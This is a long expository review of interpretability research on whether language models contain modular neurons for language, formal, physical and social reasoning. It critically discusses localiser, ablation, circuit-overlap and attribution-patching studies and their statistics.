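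A fairer comparison uses texts the algorithm had not seen. Yu and colleagues reduced each text to K numbers, the average activation in each module, and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category from these numbers. There were seven categories, including coding, translation and ethics, so guessing would get 14%. These are the accuracies for the largest model.

| Number of modules | Yu and colleagues | Best standard algorithm |
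|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 75.4% | 73.4% |
| 15 | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 81.8% | 79.9% |

Their modules carry more information about the categories, but with ten or more modules the advantage is only two or three points. The comparisons don't include a random division of the neurons, which did well in MoEfication, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy depends on the modules being meaningful.

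The algorithm isn't given the seven categories, but they still shaped the data. Yu and colleagues used 1,200 texts from each category and left out any text that fitted more than one. This makes clean divisions easier to find. Mixed texts, such as a request for a program and an essay about it, would have been a useful test of whether modules overlap.

The researchers had another language model name each module from the texts that activated it most. When they divided the 3-billion-parameter model into ten modules, one was named "algorithmic programming". With 20 modules, it split into more specific groups, including one for analysing and debugging code and one for software and systems. The names don't always describe skills. One set of five modules included short, direct queries, text in languages other than English, and instructions to play a role. As with the sources in the Pile, some modules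 may reflect the form of a text more than the ability it requires.

The modules were also spread differently over the layers. The programming module had the most neurons around layer 23, while the module for retrieving information and answering direct queries had the most in layers 1 and 2. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that simple functions need only early processing. But an average over a short query gives more weight to its first few tokens, so the retrieval module may partly consist of neurons that respond to the beginning of a prompt. One module for non-English text was concentrated in the early and late layers, where the clusters in Mistral also matched the pruned neurons best.

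The title calls the modules "decoupled", but they don't overlap because the method assigns every neuron to exactly one module. In the invented example with addition and French, neuron 3 matters equally for both, yet the method would have to assign it to one of them. It would also have to place neuron 1, which nothing depends on. Yu and colleagues describe the rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's main function, and suggest looking for further functions afterwards. Because of this rule, their results can't show how many neurons serve several functions.

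Yu and colleagues did not ablate any of the modules, so nobody knows whether programming depends on the programming module, or whether other skills depend on it. They could test both by removing the module and measuring performance in all seven categories. Each of the ten modules contains a tenth of the model's neurons on average, and removing any tenth would probably do some harm, so they would also need to remove random sets of the same size from the same layers for comparison.

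## Neurons for language and grammar

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing scans of people reading sentences with scans of the same people reading lists of made-up words. This comparison is called a localiser, and the areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are called the language network. People with damage confined to those areas struggle with language but can often still do arithmetic and work out what others are thinking.

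### The localiser in a language model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to language models. They used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words from the brain experiments, and recorded each unit's activation on the last token. They then scored every unit with a t-statistic:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

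Here m₁ and m₂ are the average sizes of the unit's activation on sentences and on non-words, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The 1% of units with the highest scores became the model's "language network".

A small but consistent difference can score higher than a large but variable one. A unit that averages 2.0 on sentences and 1.9 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each, has a t of about 11. A unit that averages 3.0 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 4 on each, has a t of only about 5.5.

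These units are entries in the vector that each layer passes to the next, not MLP neurons. Mistral 7B has 131,072 of them (4,096 in each of 32 layers), compared with 458,752 MLP neurons. Each MLP neuron can add to all 4,096 entries of its layer's output, so a single entry mixes the output of thousands of neurons. Most of an entry's value also carries over to the next layer, so a set of 1,310 selected units may contain the same few entries repeated across many layers. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether individual MLP neurons specialise in language.

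### Removing the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues set the selected units to zero in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters and repeated this with random sets of the same size. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests language understanding more broadly. These are the average scores for the ten models.

| Test | Intact | Without the top 1% | Without a random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
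| SyntaxGym | 80.8 | 34.4 | 78.0 |
| BLiMP | 82.7 | 58.7 | 80.8 |
| GLUE | 56.5 | 41.3 | 54.0 |

Guessing would score 50 on BLiMP, so the models lost nearly three quarters of their advantage over guessing. They also stopped producing sensible text. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still finished the sentence when random units were removed instead.

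The selected units responded specifically to language. They were more active on new sentences than on scrambled words or grammatical sentences with invented nouns and verbs, and more active on ordinary language than on equations or computer code. Small sets of them also predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, although this advantage was no longer statistically reliable when the sets contained 1% of the units.

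The damage is harder to interpret. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) suggest in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the localiser may have found outliers. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding their values can ruin a model. Setting them to zero would harm grammar along with the model's other abilities.

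An outlier wouldn't be selected for its size alone, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves t unchanged. But an outlier whose activation differs reliably between sentences and non-words would rank highly, and deleting it could be disastrous. The results for Gemma-2B fit this pattern well. Removing 46 language units lowered its average score from 70 to 45. Removing a random 0.5% of its units lowered the score by less than a point, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine, perhaps because one of the three random sets included a critical unit. Removing the same share of language units from Llama-3.1-8B as from Gemma-2B lowered its score by less than two points. A comparison with random units of similar average activation would show how much of the damage comes from outliers.

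There is also no evidence that other abilities survive when a model loses its language units, whereas people with damaged language areas can still do sums. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without these units can't understand a question, so it fails at any task posed in words. The experiment shows that language depends on the selected units, but not that the units are specific to language.

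### Reasoning and other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localisers from neuroscience. They looked for reasoning units by comparing hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with easy ones, such as 7 + 15. They looked for units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, by comparing ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or other record. The stories in the second set also involve false information, but they don't require anyone to believe it.

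The results were mixed. Removing the top 1% of reasoning units from ten models lowered their average score on multiple-choice maths from 37.5% to 34.3%, while removing random units lowered it to 35.7%. Several models already scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. The gap was much larger in Phi-3.5-Mini, which scored 32% after losing its reasoning units and 42% after losing random ones.

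For theory of mind, the average score fell from 65% to about 60% whether the removed units were selected or random, but individual models differed a lot. Removing the selected units from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score from 81% to 65% on questions about false beliefs and left it at 75% on questions about true ones, as would be expected if the model had a theory-of-mind module. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing random units had a far larger effect than removing the selected ones.

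In a larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), including two of the same researchers, tested 11 language models and 5 models that also handle images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Removing the units the localiser ranked highest did not do significantly more damage than removing random units or the least active ones. On one maths test, removing the least active units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing units found by the maths localiser did more damage than removing those found by the theory-of-mind localiser.

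This doesn't show that the models lack units for reasoning or theory of mind. The localiser always returns 1% of the units, even when no unit distinguishes the two conditions, and with only 20 stories many units will get a high score by chance. Jamaa and colleagues recommend a wider range of stories and problems. They also suggest looking inside the layers, which would include the MLP neurons, instead of only at the layers' outputs.

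### Telling inputs apart

More stories would reduce the noise but would not solve a more basic problem. A localiser finds units that respond differently to two kinds of input, but the model may not use those units for the task. In the invented example with addition and French, a localiser would select neuron 1, although nothing depends on it, and miss neuron 4, which the model needs for addition.

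In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found a similar gap with individual MLP neurons. When they held the neurons most selective for a concept at a fixed value, the model's text got worse instead of shifting towards the concept.

Sentences and lists of non-words may also differ in ways the researcher didn't intend. Models split unfamiliar words into several tokens, so AlKhamissi and colleagues cut each input to at most 12 tokens. Lists of non-words would therefore often have ended partway through a word, while most sentences would have ended on a whole word. Some "language" units may respond partly to that difference, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the units also preferred sentences to scrambled real words.

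### Kinds of grammatical agreement

Comparing two nearly identical sentences avoids many of these differences. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the BLiMP test, which has 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 points of English grammar. One sentence in each pair is correct and the other has an error, as in "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". For each point of grammar, they selected the 1% of units whose activations were most reliably larger on the correct sentences. They studied layer outputs, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

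They first checked that the method gave consistent results. When they split the pairs in half and selected units from each half separately, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the point of grammar. They then repeated the test using only correct sentences, half of them labelled "ungrammatical" at random. The overlap was 1.03%, close to the 1% expected by chance. This also counts against the idea that the method selects the same outliers whatever the contrast.

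The main question was whether different kinds of agreement use the same units. English has agreement between subject and verb ("the cats sleep"), between determiner and noun ("these cats"), and between a pronoun such as "herself" and the person it refers to (anaphor agreement). The table shows the average overlaps, with approximate Jaccard values calculated from the shared fractions.

| Sets compared | Shared fraction | Jaccard overlap |
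|---|---|---|
| Two points of determiner–noun agreement | 69% | 53% |
| Two points of subject–verb agreement | 40% | 25% |
| Two points of anaphor agreement | 23% | 13% |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15–23% | 8–13% |
| Agreement and other grammar | 6–8% | 3–4% |
| Chance | 1% | 0.5% |

Agreement seems to be a real category in these models, but some other categories that linguists use do not. For example, two points of grammar about quantifiers shared few units, although each had its own consistent set. No unit in any model was in all 67 sets, so there is no sign of a general grammar unit.

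Some of the units shared between kinds of agreement may respond to any unexpected word rather than to agreement specifically. Kryvosheieva and colleagues made another set of pairs by replacing a noun or verb with an unrelated one, which changes the meaning but leaves the grammar correct. The units for these swaps made up 13% of the agreement units. That is only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement, and more than the overlap between agreement and other grammar.

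The units' location could also raise the overlap. In a separate search of the outputs of attention and MLP blocks, the units for subject–verb and determiner–noun agreement were concentrated in the final layers. If both sets of units fell within the same tenth of the model, the overlap expected by chance would be 10% instead of 1%.

Gemma, the only model tested on agreement in Russian and Chinese, gave broadly similar results. Among 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject–verb agreement.

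To test whether the models' performance on grammar depends on the selected units, the researchers set them to zero and measured accuracy on new pairs for the same point of grammar. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. Gemma and Mistral accounted for most of the difference, with drops of 21 and 13 points, while DeepSeek's accuracy fell by less than 1 point. Removing 5% of the units lowered accuracy by 15.2 points for selected units and 12.7 for random units, so the choice of units made much less difference.

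Replacing activations with a mean instead of zero also narrowed the gap, to 7.9 against 5.8 points. This may not be a serious problem, because the replacement seems to have been a single mean over all units, which was almost zero in five of the seven models. The extra damage from random units therefore probably came from the other two. Using each unit's own mean would be a fairer test.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the units for one point of grammar and measured the damage only to that same point, so the removals did not test whether different kinds of agreement rely on the same units. To confirm that, they would need to remove the subject–verb units and see whether the model also starts to accept "these cat". They list this gap among the study's limitations.

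### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

Hanna and colleagues asked more broadly whether language models separate formal from functional linguistic ability, a distinction taken from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal ability means getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meaning, while functional ability means using language for things like reasoning and recalling facts. In people, the brain's language network handles the formal side. If models work the same way, formal tasks should share many mechanisms with each other and few with functional tasks.

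Researchers compared five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks included subject–verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she", and forming the plural of an invented noun. The functional ones included naming a country's capital, remembering which box holds an object, and choosing a year later than a given one.

For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small part of the model that can do the task almost alone. Their graph of the model has attention heads and MLP layers as its points and the connections between them as its edges. They ran the model on pairs of inputs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and estimated how much each edge matters:

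effect ≈ (z′ − z) · g

Here z and z′ are the outputs of the component where the edge starts, for the original and altered inputs. The gradient g is the rate at which the answer's score changes with the input to the component where the edge ends. The calculation averages g over several points between the two inputs because a single gradient is often inaccurate. If nothing later uses a component's output, g and the effect are both zero, however much the output changes. This addresses the main weakness of the localiser. Han and colleagues use almost the same estimate for MLP neurons in much larger models.

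Hanna and colleagues then kept the edges with the largest effects and gave all the others their values from the altered input. They measured how much of the original performance remained:

faithfulness = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

In this formula, m is the intact model's score, m₀ its score on the altered input, and m_C its score with only the circuit working normally. If m is 0.8 and m₀ is −0.8, a circuit that scores 0.56 has a faithfulness of 1.36/1.6, or 85%. They used the smallest circuit that reached 85%. On average, it contained 0.7% of the edges for subject–verb agreement and 3% for a task about the colours of objects.

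| Tasks compared | Median Jaccard overlap of edges |
|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 |
| One formal and one functional | 0.11 |

All of these overlaps are far above chance, which is at most about 0.015 for circuits this small. But formal tasks overlapped with each other only slightly more than with functional tasks, so there was no sign of a single language network. Differences in circuit size account for some of the low values, because a circuit with 0.7% of the edges and one with 3% can't have a Jaccard overlap above about 0.24, even if one contains the other.

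The clearest overlaps were between more similar tasks. Naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and three tasks about keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27. Arithmetic written only in symbols still had some overlap with the formal tasks, so the overlap between formal and functional tasks doesn't seem to come from the functional tasks being written in words.

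Every circuit included all the model's MLP layers, and most of the edges common to all tasks connected those layers. Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with a finer unit to see whether the result would change. These units, which they call neurons, are the individual entries in each component's output, and again not MLP neurons as defined here. Overlaps were generally low within and between the two groups.

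### Running one task with another's circuit

Hanna and colleagues found more support for a division between formal and functional tasks by testing whether one task's circuit could perform another task. With circuits made of edges, the median faithfulness was 0.11 between two formal tasks, 0.14 between two functional tasks, and 0.01 or 0.05 between a formal and a functional task, depending on which task's circuit was used. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks ended up together. The five also grouped together with circuits made of whole components and with circuits made of single entries, where the division was clearer.

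Even so, a median of 0.11 means that a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another. But a low score doesn't prove that two tasks use separate components. If a task needs ten components in sequence and another task's circuit contains nine of them, the score could be close to zero despite the overlap.

This test keeps one circuit and disrupts everything else, so it shows whether that circuit is enough for another task, but not whether it is necessary. Hanna and colleagues did not remove the grammar circuits and check whether the model could still name capitals or compare years, which would have tested necessity.

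## Forty-six reasoning and language tasks in six large models

Hanna and colleagues treated naming capitals, tracking objects and comparing years as one kind of ability. The human brain seems to divide such abilities further, with separate networks for formal problems, physical events and other people's minds. Han and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether language models have the same divisions. They studied individual MLP neurons in models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, whereas Hanna and colleagues had studied models of up to 8 billion.

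### Four domains

The 46 tasks fall into four domains, each matched to a brain network.

| Domain | Brain network | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Language network | 8 | Subject–verb agreement, plurals of invented words |
| Formal reasoning | Multiple-demand network, active in many kinds of difficult thinking | 20 | Arithmetic, syllogisms, the output of short Python programs |
| Physical reasoning | Intuitive-physics network | 9 | Whether an object floats, melts or breaks |
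| Social reasoning | Theory-of-mind network | 9 | What someone feels, wants or believes |

Code is in the same domain as arithmetic because reading code mainly activates the multiple-demand network in people. For many of the other tasks, nobody has checked which network people use, so those assignments are informed guesses.

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are" and "The key on the table" with "is". An addition task pairs 86 + 15 with 86 + 16, and in a social task, Ali has just won or just lost a competition. Most tasks have about 1,000 pairs.

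The six models are Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (32 and 72 billion), OLMo-2 (32 billion), Llama-3.1 (70 billion) and Mistral-Large (123 billion). They have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons each. For each model, the researchers used only the pairs in which it got both prompts right, and dropped any task where these made up less than 60% of the pairs. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time. This left all 46 tasks for the larger Qwen model and 35 for OLMo-2.

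### Attribution patching

The direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to give it the activation it has on the other prompt, rerun the model and see how the answer changes. With over a million neurons, this would take over a million runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. According to *AtP* (2024), it needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients.

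Let M be the model's preference for the right answer, here its score for "are" minus its score for "is". The estimate for neuron i is

attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂M/∂zᵢ

Like Hanna and colleagues' estimate for edges, this multiplies the change in activation between the two prompts by a gradient. The gradient here is the rate at which M changes with the neuron's activation. Four invented neurons show how the two factors combine.

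| Neuron | Activation, "The keys" | Activation, "The key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| S | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Neuron P responds to the plural and pushes the model towards "are". Neuron Q responds to the plural just as strongly, but the choice of verb doesn't depend on it. A localiser would select both. Neuron R has a large influence on the verb, but its activation is the same for both prompts, so it can't help the model choose the right one. Neuron S pushes the model towards the wrong verb.

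Han and colleagues calculate this at the last token before the answer, sum it over all pairs in a task, and select the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals. That gives between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. This excludes neurons like S, which resemble the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found. Selecting only for positive totals makes a big difference to the list. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, applied the same method to a small model during training and found a Jaccard overlap of at most 0.28 between the neurons with the highest positive scores and those with the largest scores of either sign.

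The formula is exact only if M changes in a straight line between the two activation values. If M rises steeply at first and then levels off, the slope at the start overstates the total change. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that, for connections between a model's components, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects and tended to be about twice as large. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) traced 80% of the error in GPT-2 to four components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction that accounts for the curve's bend.

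The errors should be smaller for MLP neurons, because the error from curvature grows roughly with the square of the change, and one neuron usually changes the model's internal vectors much less than a whole attention head or layer does.

Even so, a list of top neurons depends on the method that produced it. Li and Subramani used two attribution methods on models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the sets of neurons the methods selected for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16. The neurons also varied between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons that ranked in the top 10% for a single example did so in at least half of the task's examples. A task's list therefore averages over problems that the model solves with largely different neurons.

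### Overlap within and between domains

Pairs of tasks from the same domain had an average Jaccard overlap of 12.9%, compared with 3.0% for pairs from different domains. These figures, from the paper's main text, are averages over all pairs of tasks. The supplement reports model-by-model averages of 12.6% and 3.0%. The small difference is probably because more tasks were kept for some models than for others.

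In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each task's set contains 1,769 neurons. At these average overlaps, two tasks in the same domain would share about 400 neurons and two tasks in different domains about 100, compared with about two for random sets.

Han and colleagues describe the sets for different domains as "largely distinct", and about 94% of the neurons in one set are missing from the other. But the 3.0% overlap is 60 times the 0.05% expected by chance. The paper compares this overlap only with the overlap within domains, so readers can easily miss how much the domains share.

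Location explains part of this, because the neurons for all three kinds of reasoning are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, while language also uses many neurons in the early layers. But to reach 3.0% by chance, two sets would both have to come from the same 1.7% of the neurons, which is about one layer of a 64-layer model. The sets are spread much more widely than that, so different domains probably rely on some of the same neurons. Some of these may serve a function that many tasks need, such as choosing between two possible answers.

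The averages also differ between domains.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Language is the most separate domain. Excluding language tasks raises the average overlap between tasks from different domains from 3.0% to about 4.4%. If language tasks overlap equally little with each kind of reasoning, the table implies an overlap of about 6% between a physical and a social task, not far below the 8.6% for two social tasks.

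The prompt format could be one reason. Seven of the physical tasks and three of the social ones give the model two labelled examples and a third case to label. Some neurons may help the model follow that format whether the label is "floats" or "immoral".

Two tasks can use the same neurons for different computations. Suppose two neurons are active in both physical and social tasks, and later layers use the sum of their activations for physics and the difference for social reasoning. Both neurons matter to both domains, but the two signals are separate. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found a case like this in small recurrent networks trained on several tasks. In one type of network, removing neurons could not damage either of two tasks without also damaging the other, but removing particular combinations of activations could.

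Han and colleagues tested whether the overlaps alone would reveal the four domains. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based on the overlaps, without the domain labels, and compared these groups with the domains using the adjusted Rand index. The ordinary Rand index is the share of task pairs on which two groupings agree, either by putting both tasks in the same group or by separating them. The adjusted version corrects for chance agreement, so random groupings average 0 and identical ones score 1.

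For example, suppose the true groups are {A, B} and {C, D} and the algorithm returns {A, B, C} and {D}. The groupings agree on three of the six pairs, because both put A with B and both separate D from A and from B. Random groups of the same sizes would also agree on three pairs, so the adjusted index is 0.

The overlaps scored 0.78, so the algorithm recovered most of the four domains but not all. The score doesn't show that four is the natural number of groups, because the algorithm had to return four. The overlaps also followed a similar pattern across models. If one pair of tasks overlapped more than another in one model, the same was true in a second model about 85% of the time.

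### Disturbing one task's neurons during another

Attribution scores are estimates, so Han and colleagues also replaced the activations of one task's top neurons while the model did a different task, and measured directly how much this hurt performance. For instance, they could take the neurons that matter for choosing "boy" after "that" and "boys" after "those". They would then run the model on "The keys on the table", but give those neurons the values they have for "The key on the table". If subject–verb agreement depends on the same neurons, the model should shift from "are" towards "is".

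They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of different tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains. These figures are also from the main text; the model-by-model averages in the supplement are 23.5 and 2.7.

| Domain the neurons came from | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
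|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The formal tasks raise the average considerably. There are 20 of them, so they account for two thirds of the pairs within domains. If each domain counted equally, the average drop would be about 19 points. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as adding two numbers and adding three, so it would be surprising if they shared no neurons.

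The social result is the weakest. Disturbing social neurons lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9 points, but disturbing neurons from other domains also lowered it by 3.7 points. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15), as could the difference between the two social figures in the table (p = 0.07). The nine tasks range from recognising joy to judging whether opening someone's mail is appropriate, and the models may not process these as one kind of problem. Earlier localiser studies also had mixed results for theory of mind.

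For language, the evidence is much stronger than in those studies, where removing language units left models unable to produce sensible text. Here, disturbing the neurons for a language task hardly affected reasoning. Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set 5% of its neurons to zero, chosen for their importance to language, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. When they removed the physical reasoning neurons instead, its grammar was fine but it got the physics wrong. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation and treat it as the best evidence for separate systems, though this example comes from one question put to one model.

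### False information and missing information

The large drops come from giving the neurons misleading values. Uninformative values caused much smaller drops. The results for Qwen2.5-32B list the drop on tasks in the same domain first and the drop in other domains second.

| Domain | Value on the altered prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
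| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

In every row, the tasks in the same domain suffer more, so the pattern doesn't depend on the kind of ablation.

But the table also shows that a model depends little on another task's top neurons. With those neurons set to zero, it lost fewer than nine points on average in any domain. This makes sense if the top 0.1% of neurons carry much of the signal that distinguishes the two prompts, while thousands of others carry enough of it to give the right answer without them. A researcher who deleted these neurons and measured only accuracy could conclude that they hardly matter.

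### Where the cutoff falls

The 0.1% cutoff is arbitrary, so Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with others. The last column gives the overlap expected from random sets of the same size.

| Share of neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
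| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

The difference between the two kinds of overlap was statistically significant at every cutoff, so it isn't an artefact of choosing 0.1%. But its size depends heavily on the cutoff. At 5%, tasks from different domains overlap almost as much as tasks from the same domain.

According to the paper, larger sets overlap more by chance, but this explains only a small part of the fall in the ratio. Subtracting the chance values from the 5% row leaves 11.5% and 7.6%, and their ratio is still only 1.5. Most of the fall must therefore come from the neurons themselves. The few with the largest effects are fairly specific to a domain, while the many with smaller effects are mostly shared.

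The ablations show the same thing. In Qwen2.5-32B, with each domain counted equally, disturbing the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points in the same domain and 1.2 points in other domains. With the top 5%, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6 points. Selective pruning also did little damage to other abilities at first and more as the deletions continued. Both results suggest specialised cores surrounded by shared neurons, and neither fits a model made of fully separate modules.

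### A model that can't do the tasks

The pattern might come from the prompts rather than from anything the models have learned about reasoning. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The model got both prompts right on 77% of the language pairs, but on 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. It scored below the 25% expected from guessing on those last three types because it usually preferred the same answer for both prompts.

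Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. So the prompts and the method alone don't produce the clear separation between kinds of reasoning that appears in the large models.

GPT-2 has two weaknesses as a control. First, it has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so the top 0.1% is a set of 37, and the overlap between any two sets is only a few neurons. Second, attribution patching identifies neurons that turn the difference between two prompts into a different answer, so it can identify little when that difference barely affects the model's output. A large model might process the difference and still group the tasks by wording.

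An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a better comparison. Li and Li did something similar with Pythia-410M, recording its neurons at every step from the start of training. Up to step 85, the model had hardly learned the physical tasks, and these overlapped with each other about as much as with tasks from other domains. This agrees with the GPT-2 result.

But some of the overlap existed before training. With random weights, two tests of determiner–noun agreement, one with regular nouns and one with irregular nouns, shared 15% of their top 1% of neurons, compared with 1% by chance. This is a Jaccard overlap of about 8%, close to the 9.8% that Han and colleagues found within domains at the same cutoff. By step 85 of training, the two tests shared 54% of their top neurons.

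These two tests are almost the same, and when Li and Li compared either with a version that has an adjective before the noun, the shared fraction before training was under 3%. Still, both are among the 46 tasks and show how much two tasks can overlap just because their prompts have the same structure. Pochinkov and colleagues ran untrained copies of their models, but Han and colleagues did not do this for their six, so we don't know how much of the 12.9% was there before training.

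### Wording and format

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. Physical problems mention lakes, lamps and glass, while social problems mention people and what they do to each other. To see whether this explains the overlaps, Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts were in four ways:

- TF-IDF compares the words in the prompts and gives rare words more weight.
- GloVe represents each word by a vector, so that words used in similar contexts are close together.
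- SBERT, a small transformer, represents the meaning of a whole sentence by a vector.
- The last measure uses the vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to tokens before its first layer.

They clustered the tasks by each measure, as they had done with the neurons. They also estimated how much more two tasks overlap when they are in the same domain, after allowing for the similarity of their prompts. The last column gives this estimate in standard deviations.

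| Grouping based on | Adjusted Rand index | Remaining effect of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 | – |
| SBERT | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| GloVe | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| TF-IDF | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B token vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

None of the measures recovers the domains as well as the neurons do, and the effect of domain remains statistically significant after controlling for each of them. Shared vocabulary therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the remaining effect is much smaller with SBERT than with the other three, so sentence meaning may account for a good part of the pattern. Some similarity in meaning within a domain is unavoidable, because a problem about floating objects has to mention objects and liquids.

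These measures compare the prompts but not the answers. Arithmetic tasks and many code tasks end in a number, while the emotion tasks end in words like "joyful" and "sad". Attribution patching selects neurons that favour one answer over another, so a neuron that favours a particular digit could appear in the sets for addition, multiplication and Python loops, even if the model computes each differently. In tests with artificial sentences, Li and Li found that changing the answer word replaced about 85% of the selected neurons.

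In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, the same MIT group provides direct evidence that format matters. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words, then compared the top 1% of neurons for each format.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average Jaccard overlap with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
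| English words | 36.4% | 14.5% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 7.8% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 6.9% |

A sum in digits and the same sum in Spanish share fewer neurons than two different tasks in one domain, which share 9.8% at this cutoff, although the two comparisons use different models. If the kind of reasoning alone determined which neurons a task uses, the two sums should share many more.

Another explanation, suggested by the low accuracy, is that the models often don't perform the same calculation when the numbers are in words. Models with a larger overlap between the neurons for digits and those for English were better at the English sums (r = 0.75). Within a model, sums that made more use of the neurons for digits were also more likely to be right. These results support the view that shared neurons reflect shared computation, at least in part.

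When a model can do a task in several formats, it may use some of the same neurons or attention heads for each. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. The three formats overlapped most in small sets of the highest-ranked neurons, while lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that 73% of the attention heads it identified for a task were shared between two ways of prompting for it.

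A fairer test of the domains would compare tasks that differ in subject but not in format, and the 46 tasks already include some. Three social tasks and seven physical tasks share a format with two labelled examples. If the neurons for those three social tasks overlap more with the neurons for the other social tasks than with those for the seven physical tasks, then the overlap depends on the kind of reasoning rather than the format; otherwise, it depends on the format. The published averages combine these pairs with all the others, so they don't show which is true.

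### The comparison with brains

Han and colleagues use a standard argument from biology to suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. Bats and whales evolved echolocation separately, which suggests that it is a good solution to a problem they both face. If brains and language models both keep language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning separate, that separation may be a good solution too.

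The argument requires two independent cases, but language models aren't independent of human brains, because they learn from human writing. People write about feelings in novels and letters, and about materials in manuals and textbooks. A model could separate social from physical reasoning because its training text does, whether or not the separation helps it reason. The six models aren't independent of each other either. They are all transformers and probably learned from much of the same web text, so it is unsurprising that their results are similar.

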